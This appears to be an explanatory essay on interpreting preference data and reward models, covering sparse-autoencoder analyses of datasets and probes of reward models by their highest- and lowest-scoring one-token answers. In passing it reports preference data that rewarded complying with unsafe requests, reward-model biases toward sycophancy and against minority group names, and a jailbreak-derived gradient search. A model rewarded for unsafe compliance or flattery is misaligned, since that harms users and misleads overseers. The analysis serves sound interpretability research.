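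In PRISM, where people discussed values and controversial topics with several chatbots, annotators ranked four answers at a time, which gives six pairs. When Movva and colleagues analysed choices, they used only the pair of best and worst answers and treated the other five pairs as ties. They still trained the SAE on all the pairs, so the filter affects the expressed preferences but not the measurable ones.

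How much this could exaggerate an effect depends on the data, but a simple model gives a rough estimate. Suppose the appeal of each of the four answers is drawn from a standard bell curve, and one answer has an attribute that adds half a standard deviation to its appeal.

| Pairs used to measure the attribute's effect | Win rate of the answer with the attribute |
|---|---|
| The answer against a random one of the other three | 64% |
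| Only cases where it came first or last, against the answer at the other end | 74% |

The attribute is equally attractive in both rows, but anyone who compared the second figure with a win rate from a dataset without such a filter would conclude that PRISM's annotators cared more about it. The filter therefore complicates the comparisons between datasets, although it can't explain why the preference for jokes reversed direction.

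The way developers generate responses is another kind of selection. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, and its features were mostly about tone, style and whether the model answered. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers meant to reflect diverse values, and the features were more about content, such as practical steps versus changes of mindset. Both projects gave people the same instruction for starting conversations. The preferences people seem to have therefore depend partly on which differences they could vote on.

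Wedgwood and colleagues also studied Reddit comments from forums about academia and legal advice, where GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit's users only about 30% of the time, compared with about 70% on the other datasets. Random choices would agree half the time, so 30% means systematic disagreement. The disagreement may be real, since GPT-5.1 seemed to favour long, formal answers and Reddit's users short, informal ones. But reversing one set of labels would turn 70% agreement into 30%, so a coding error could also explain the result. The findings from these forums, such as GPT-5.1's apparent dislike of advice to file a lawsuit, depend on ruling out such an error.

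### Drawing pairs from every distance

The most direct alternative to reading extreme pairs is to include similar ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues do this by sampling pairs from several bands of embedding distance. A language model turns reasons for choosing into named dimensions, and another round of comparisons scores each option on each dimension. A regression then finds the direction in the embedding that best predicts each dimension's scores. As a result, a person's choices have to determine only 10 or 15 weights instead of 4,096.

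Their two experiments tested whether this helps. In one, 450 people judged which of two actions in a moral dilemma was more ethical, and in the other, 449 people picked which of two films they would rather watch. Each person made 20 choices from pairs that again covered a range of distances, so the results don't depend only on easy contrasts. For people who simply chose, the named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

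Random directions are a weak baseline because most of them have little to do with how films or dilemmas differ. The named dimensions did better than ten PCA directions, a stronger baseline, for dilemmas and about as well for films. That is still a good result, since people can read the names, but it means much less of the improvement can be credited to what the dimensions mean.

In other conditions, people could also correct the model's guesses about their tastes. For films, letting them accept or remove each guess changed accuracy by −0.7 points, indistinguishable from zero, yet people clearly preferred the resulting summaries. Approval of a description is therefore weak evidence that it predicts anything, and the same is true of the expert ratings of the features from human feedback.

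Neither experiment isolates the effect of the sampling, because Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't rerun the method with random pairs or with only the most distant ones. The improvement could come entirely from the language model's ideas about why people choose things. Their experiments with people also covered only dilemmas and films. For chatbot responses, the method's 15 dimensions captured 6% of the variation between options, against 15% to 17% in the other domains, and the dimensions overlapped more. Preference data for chatbots may be harder to summarise this way.

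### Splitting the data in half, then training on it

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, ask what a model will learn from a preference dataset before anyone trains on it. They use an SAE on the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and group its features into clusters. To avoid picking pairs because they differ strongly, they first group the pairs by which features appear in either response, ignoring which response people preferred. Only then do they measure whether a feature cluster leans towards the preferred side. If $u$ is that lean for one pair, the effect for a group of pairs is

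$$\Delta = \text{average } u \text{ inside the group} - \text{average } u \text{ outside it}.$$

The subtraction removes differences that occur across the whole dataset. For example, if preferred responses are longer throughout the dataset, they will also activate more features throughout, and that difference isn't specific to the group.

The researchers then split the data into two halves, recompute each effect in both, and keep only those with the same sign. This check is useful for removing flukes, but it is loose. A pure-noise effect would have matching signs half the time, while an effect three standard errors from zero would match about 97% of the time. With many groups and feature clusters, plenty of noise would pass this check alone, although ranking by size pushes most of it down the list. The largest effects will also tend to be overestimated, because the ranking uses the same data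 as the estimates. Choosing effects on one half and measuring them on the other would correct for that. Neither step would remove a bias that affects the whole dataset, because it will appear in both halves.

Bhalla and colleagues ran a much stronger test. They trained Llama on Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, and compared its responses before and after. The predicted shifts in feature clusters accounted for 90% of the variance in the actual shifts. In a related analysis, they took the prompts that most strongly express some theme and examined how the preferred responses to them differ. Predictions from this analysis accounted for 58% of the variance. This version does select extreme examples, but that may not be why it did worse. Its themes often covered only about 0.1% of the data, which is probably too little to change a model noticeably.

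Starting from the prompts also addresses the problem with sustainability. It can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing harmless ones, while a single refusal feature would combine the two. In Dolci, the analyses pointed to examples that rewarded complying with unsafe requests, and the model did score lower on safety after training. Movva and colleagues had found a similar preference on LMArena by reading only the responses.

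The 90% figure is for feature clusters and again doesn't involve their written descriptions. A language model wrote the descriptions from random examples in each cluster instead of the strongest ones, and the researchers checked them by browsing. They didn't compare these descriptions with ones written from extreme examples, so this study doesn't isolate the benefit of random sampling either.

A comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI, by Findeis and colleagues, comes slightly closer to showing whether selecting for strong contrasts helps. That method shows a language model individual preference pairs, without selecting for strong contrasts, and condenses the model's suggestions into general principles. Movva and colleagues took ten features or principles from each method on five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted which response was chosen, compared with 28 of the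 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI found broad principles such as answering with specifics, but missed the preference for unsafe responses in LMArena. One would expect strong contrasts to reveal that sort of rare difference, but the methods also differ in almost everything else, including the use of an SAE.

The missing experiment would use the same SAE and describing model to write separate descriptions from the top five pairs, the top 5% and the whole active range, then score them all on the same random pairs, including those where the feature is zero. Cost is not much of an obstacle. With the earlier HypotheSAEs tool, describing the selected features for 20,000 restaurant reviews cost about $0.15, and scoring the descriptions another $0.19.

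## Reward models judged by their highest- and lowest-scoring words

A reward model may not have learned exactly the preferences in its training data, so researchers also study its scores directly. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues scored every possible one-token answer to a prompt. This way, the highest- and lowest-scoring answers did not depend on which responses they had collected. Their main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used ten open reward models that rank highly on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Four were built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3.

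### Every answer, one token long

The method scores every token in the vocabulary as a one-token reply to the prompt, then sorts the tokens by score. Gemma and Llama share about 85,500 tokens, so all ten models can be compared on those. Because the method scores every token, it can't miss an extreme by chance, and the list also includes the middle of the range.

But it is complete only for one-token answers. The shared tokens alone can form about 7.3 billion two-token answers, and reward models usually score much longer text. The candidate responses in *PIKA* (2025), which builds training data for language models, averaged about 1,300 tokens. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) notes that large reward models typically learn from full responses, and it uses extra training to make scores on unfinished responses consistent. Skywork, which developed three of the ten models, filtered a pool of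 378,000 preference pairs down to about 80,000 for training, according to *Skywork-Reward* (2024). About 93% of that pool was synthetic. One-token answers are probably rare in such data.

Two of the models have the same developer and preference data, but one (GRM-Gemma below) is built on Gemma and the other (GRM-Llama) on Llama. GRM-Gemma's highest-scoring answers were mostly versions of "love", "wonder" and "hope", along with "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. GRM-Llama's top answer was "freedom". GRM-Gemma's lowest-scoring answers included slurs and words for violence, while GRM-Llama's were mostly fragments of computer code.

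Christian, Kirk and colleagues suggest that GRM-Gemma's lowest scores reflect training for harmlessness and GRM-Llama's reflect training for helpfulness. That is hard to reconcile with the two models' shared preference data, so the difference seems more likely to come from their base models.

### Findings from the whole ranking

The clearest figures on disagreement come from a second set of answers, which were not limited to one token. These were about 7,500 items from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two Wikipedia items, such as "Bike lane" and "Sliced bread", and pick the one they rank higher. The researchers also collected 1.8 million of these choices, and had each reward model score the items as answers to a similar question about the greatest thing ever.

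Kendall's $\tau$ compares two rankings by taking the share of item pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking from the website's visitors. Ignoring ties, this means two models agreed on the order of about 78% of pairs, and a model agreed with people on about 65%, where chance would be 50%. The models aren't interchangeable, although their rankings are closer to each other than to the human one.

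The researchers also asked for the worst thing ever. If a model treated "worst" as the opposite of "best", its two rankings would be mirror images. Instead, many tokens scored badly on both prompts, and a few scored well on both, including "depends" and "impossible". One way to describe this is to split a token's scores for "best" and "worst" into two parts:

$$b = q + v, \qquad w = q - v.$$

Here $q$ is how acceptable the token is as an answer to either question, and $v$ is how much better it suits "best" than "worst". "Depends" has a high $q$ and a $v$ near zero, while a code fragment has a low $q$. The covariance of the two scores is $\text{Var}(q) - \text{Var}(v)$, so the rankings are opposites only if $q$ hardly varies. Scoring the same tokens on both prompts can separate $q$ from $v$, which a list of the highest-scoring answers to one prompt can't do.

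The prompt also changed which differences between words mattered. The table counts the models that showed each effect.

| Effect | "Greatest" | "Best" | "Worst" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores depend more on strength of feeling among words that match the prompt (positive for "greatest" and "best", negative for "worst") | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| More frequent words score significantly higher | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
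| The same, after controlling for how positive or negative the word is | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Christian, Kirk and colleagues compare the first effect to the way people attend to good features when choosing an option and bad ones when rejecting one. They worry that reward models trained on the question "which is better?" will be poor at telling bad responses apart. For one-word answers, a simpler explanation is that "murder" and "boredom" are both wrong answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so there is little reason for a model to score them differently. Similar scores for these words don't show that the model would also fail to separate a harmful paragraph from a dull one.

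The paper calls the frequency effect surprising, because a reward model should judge quality, and suggests that the base model's familiarity with common words affects the scores. The controlled results support this for "worst" but much less for "best", where the count fell from ten models to two. If the controlled analysis covered only words with sentiment ratings, the smaller sample might explain part of that fall. Calling common words overvalued also assumes that they aren't better answers, but an obscure word is often a worse reply to a simple question.

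A full ranking also has a weakness, because it counts every token equally. Many tokens are pieces of words or code that no chatbot would give as an answer, so some of the agreement between models comes only from their scoring these tokens low.

### Findings from the two ends

A reward model's top-ranked item can be a poor guide to the rest of its ranking. On the EloEverything items, five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. With thousands of candidates, one odd score can change which item comes first, even if the rankings are otherwise similar.

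The study's most worrying finding is about groups of people, and it also rests mainly on the highest- and lowest-scoring words. "Homosexuals" was among GRM-Llama's lowest-scoring answers to the "greatest" prompt, and "blacks" was among GRM-Gemma's. Christian, Kirk and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of preference data, and that models therefore learn to avoid these names even where they are harmless.

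The lists also allow a milder reading, that GRM-Gemma may penalise group names in general as answers to either question. When the researchers added the scores for "best" and "worst", its lowest tokens included "Whites" and "Germans" as well as "Asians", "Africans" and "Jews". Low scores for group names are desirable when the question asks for the worst. However, minorities made up most of the list, with "Jews" at the bottom, and there could still be a large gap between majority and minority names even if both rank low. Comparing the positions of all group names in the full ranking would show whether there is one.

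The human comparison has a similar limitation. Visitors to EloEverything ranked "Black people" around 200th of roughly 7,500 items, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The researchers found this gap by looking for the largest discrepancies, and they don't report a matching comparison for other groups. Visitors also saw pictures and answered a different question, and they weren't a representative sample. The models ranked "Human sexual activity" about 5,900th, while visitors ranked it 45th, so some of the gap may come from a general avoidance of sensitive subjects.

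Neither result shows how a reward model treats groups in ordinary use. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) comes closer by scoring the same full responses under prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. With a newer Skywork model, responses written for a prompt about a white person scored 0.331 higher under that prompt than under the version about a black person. Responses written for the prompt about a black person also scored higher under the prompt about a white person, but only by 0.153.

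These gaps combine a constant preference for the white prompt, of about 0.24, with a bonus of about 0.09 for responses scored under the prompt that produced them. The constant preference has no effect on a training method that compares responses only within one prompt. The bonus, which a ranking of group names could not have shown, does affect such training because it rewards a chatbot for tailoring its answers to the group.

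Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used survey answers to measure whose opinions seven other reward models favour. The ranking of demographic groups by how closely the models matched their opinions was fairly consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, but stereotypes varied from model to model. A model could therefore give a group's name a low score and still match that group's opinions well, or the reverse.

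### Love, freedom and the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" was first observed at the top of two lists. The two GRM models were also likely to exaggerate it, because their training is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities. In the 2025 analysis of all ten models, the base model's effect was significant when tested on its own, but not at the usual 5% level once the regression included leaderboard rank, size and developer.

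Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the idea with word lists that psychologists had already compiled. One list covers *agency* (individual goals, as in "success" and "freedom") and the other covers *communion* (relationships, as in "love" and "friends"). They used 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and compared the median rank of each list, so the result doesn't depend on a few words at either end of the ranking.

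Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The effect was moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Llama-based models favored agency only relative to Gemma-based models. Even their ten highest-scoring words included more communion words (3.7 on average) than agency words (2.3), so the top-ten lists alone would have been somewhat misleading.

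Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion, so size could have explained part of the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore trained reward models of similar size from each base, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but never closed. Reducing it seemed to take around 100,000 pairs or more, and a model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the others beyond that point. This is strong evidence that the base model causes part of the difference, at least for one-word answers.

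They also traced the difference to the base models by comparing the probabilities $p$ and $q$ that Gemma and Llama give to each token. The raw log ratio was a bad way to find the extremes, because it favoured junk that neither model would ever produce. They used

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

instead. Suppose a code fragment's probability rises from $10^{-12}$ in Gemma to $10^{-9}$ in Llama, while that of "Freedom" rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The raw log ratio is 6.9 for the fragment and only 1.8 for "Freedom". After weighting, the fragment's score is almost zero and that of "Freedom" is about 0.63. On the real models, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama with a Gemma model.

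The same problem affects the reward models' own extremes. In an idealised version of training with a reward model, the final probability of an answer $y$ is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly it counts. Suppose the base model says "love" 20% of the time and "sonder" one time in a million, and "sonder" has a reward 3 points higher. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model will still say "love" about 10,000 times as often. As with images constructed to maximise a unit's activation, the highest-scoring answer may be one that hardly ever occurs.

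### Whether one word predicts an ordinary answer

The 2025 study also looked at longer answers, using a search method developed for jailbreaks. The method starts with a string, uses the model's gradient to propose replacement tokens, and keeps changes that move the score in the desired direction. It isn't guaranteed to find the highest- or lowest-scoring answer, so some extremes can again be missing.

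The searches, all on GRM-Gemma, repeated several patterns from the one-token lists. Code scored badly on every prompt, "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring answers to both "greatest" and "worst", and answers that called the question subjective scored well. But one of the highest-scoring three-token answers was "LIFE" with a bold marker before it and a full stop after it, which scored 9.4. "LIFE" alone scored no more than about 4, so the formatting added more than five points, or nearly four standard deviations of the model's one-token scores. The highest-scoring longer answers were ungrammatical strings that mixed "authentic Love" with "Cheers friend!" These answers are still extremes, and a normal chatbot probably wouldn't write them.

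Christian and colleagues call these searches preliminary evidence that the one-token findings generalise. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a word's score predicts the scores of ordinary responses that express the same idea. The nearest result is in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), which compared scores for unfinished and finished responses to 50 prompts. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. The paper used a different reward model, and its opening blocks were part of the finished responses, whereas a one-word answer is not part of the longer response it would be compared with. Even with that overlap, the first block's score accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in final scores.

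Some important biases can hardly show up in single words. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that five strong reward models still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and favoured the styles of particular models. One-token answers all have the same length, and they are too short to reveal much about the other biases.

A direct test could start with a few hundred words from every part of the ranking. For each word, a language model would rewrite ordinary responses to emphasise the idea it expresses more or less, using the double rewrite from *RATE* to cancel side effects. The test would then measure whether the word's score predicts the change in the response's score, and whether Llama-based models favour responses about freedom more than Gemma-based ones do. *RewardExplainer* (2026) already does something similar, but starts from responses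 instead of words. It proposes explanations for the scores of 50 pairs of sampled responses, then filters them with counterfactual tests. The surviving explanations included redundant elaboration and prestigious language, which a list of single words would be unlikely to suggest.

A test of whether one-word scores predict effects on full responses would need to include words from the middle of the ranking. If the scores followed a bell curve and had a true correlation of 0.2 with those effects, a test that used only the top and bottom 5% of words would give a correlation of about 0.39.
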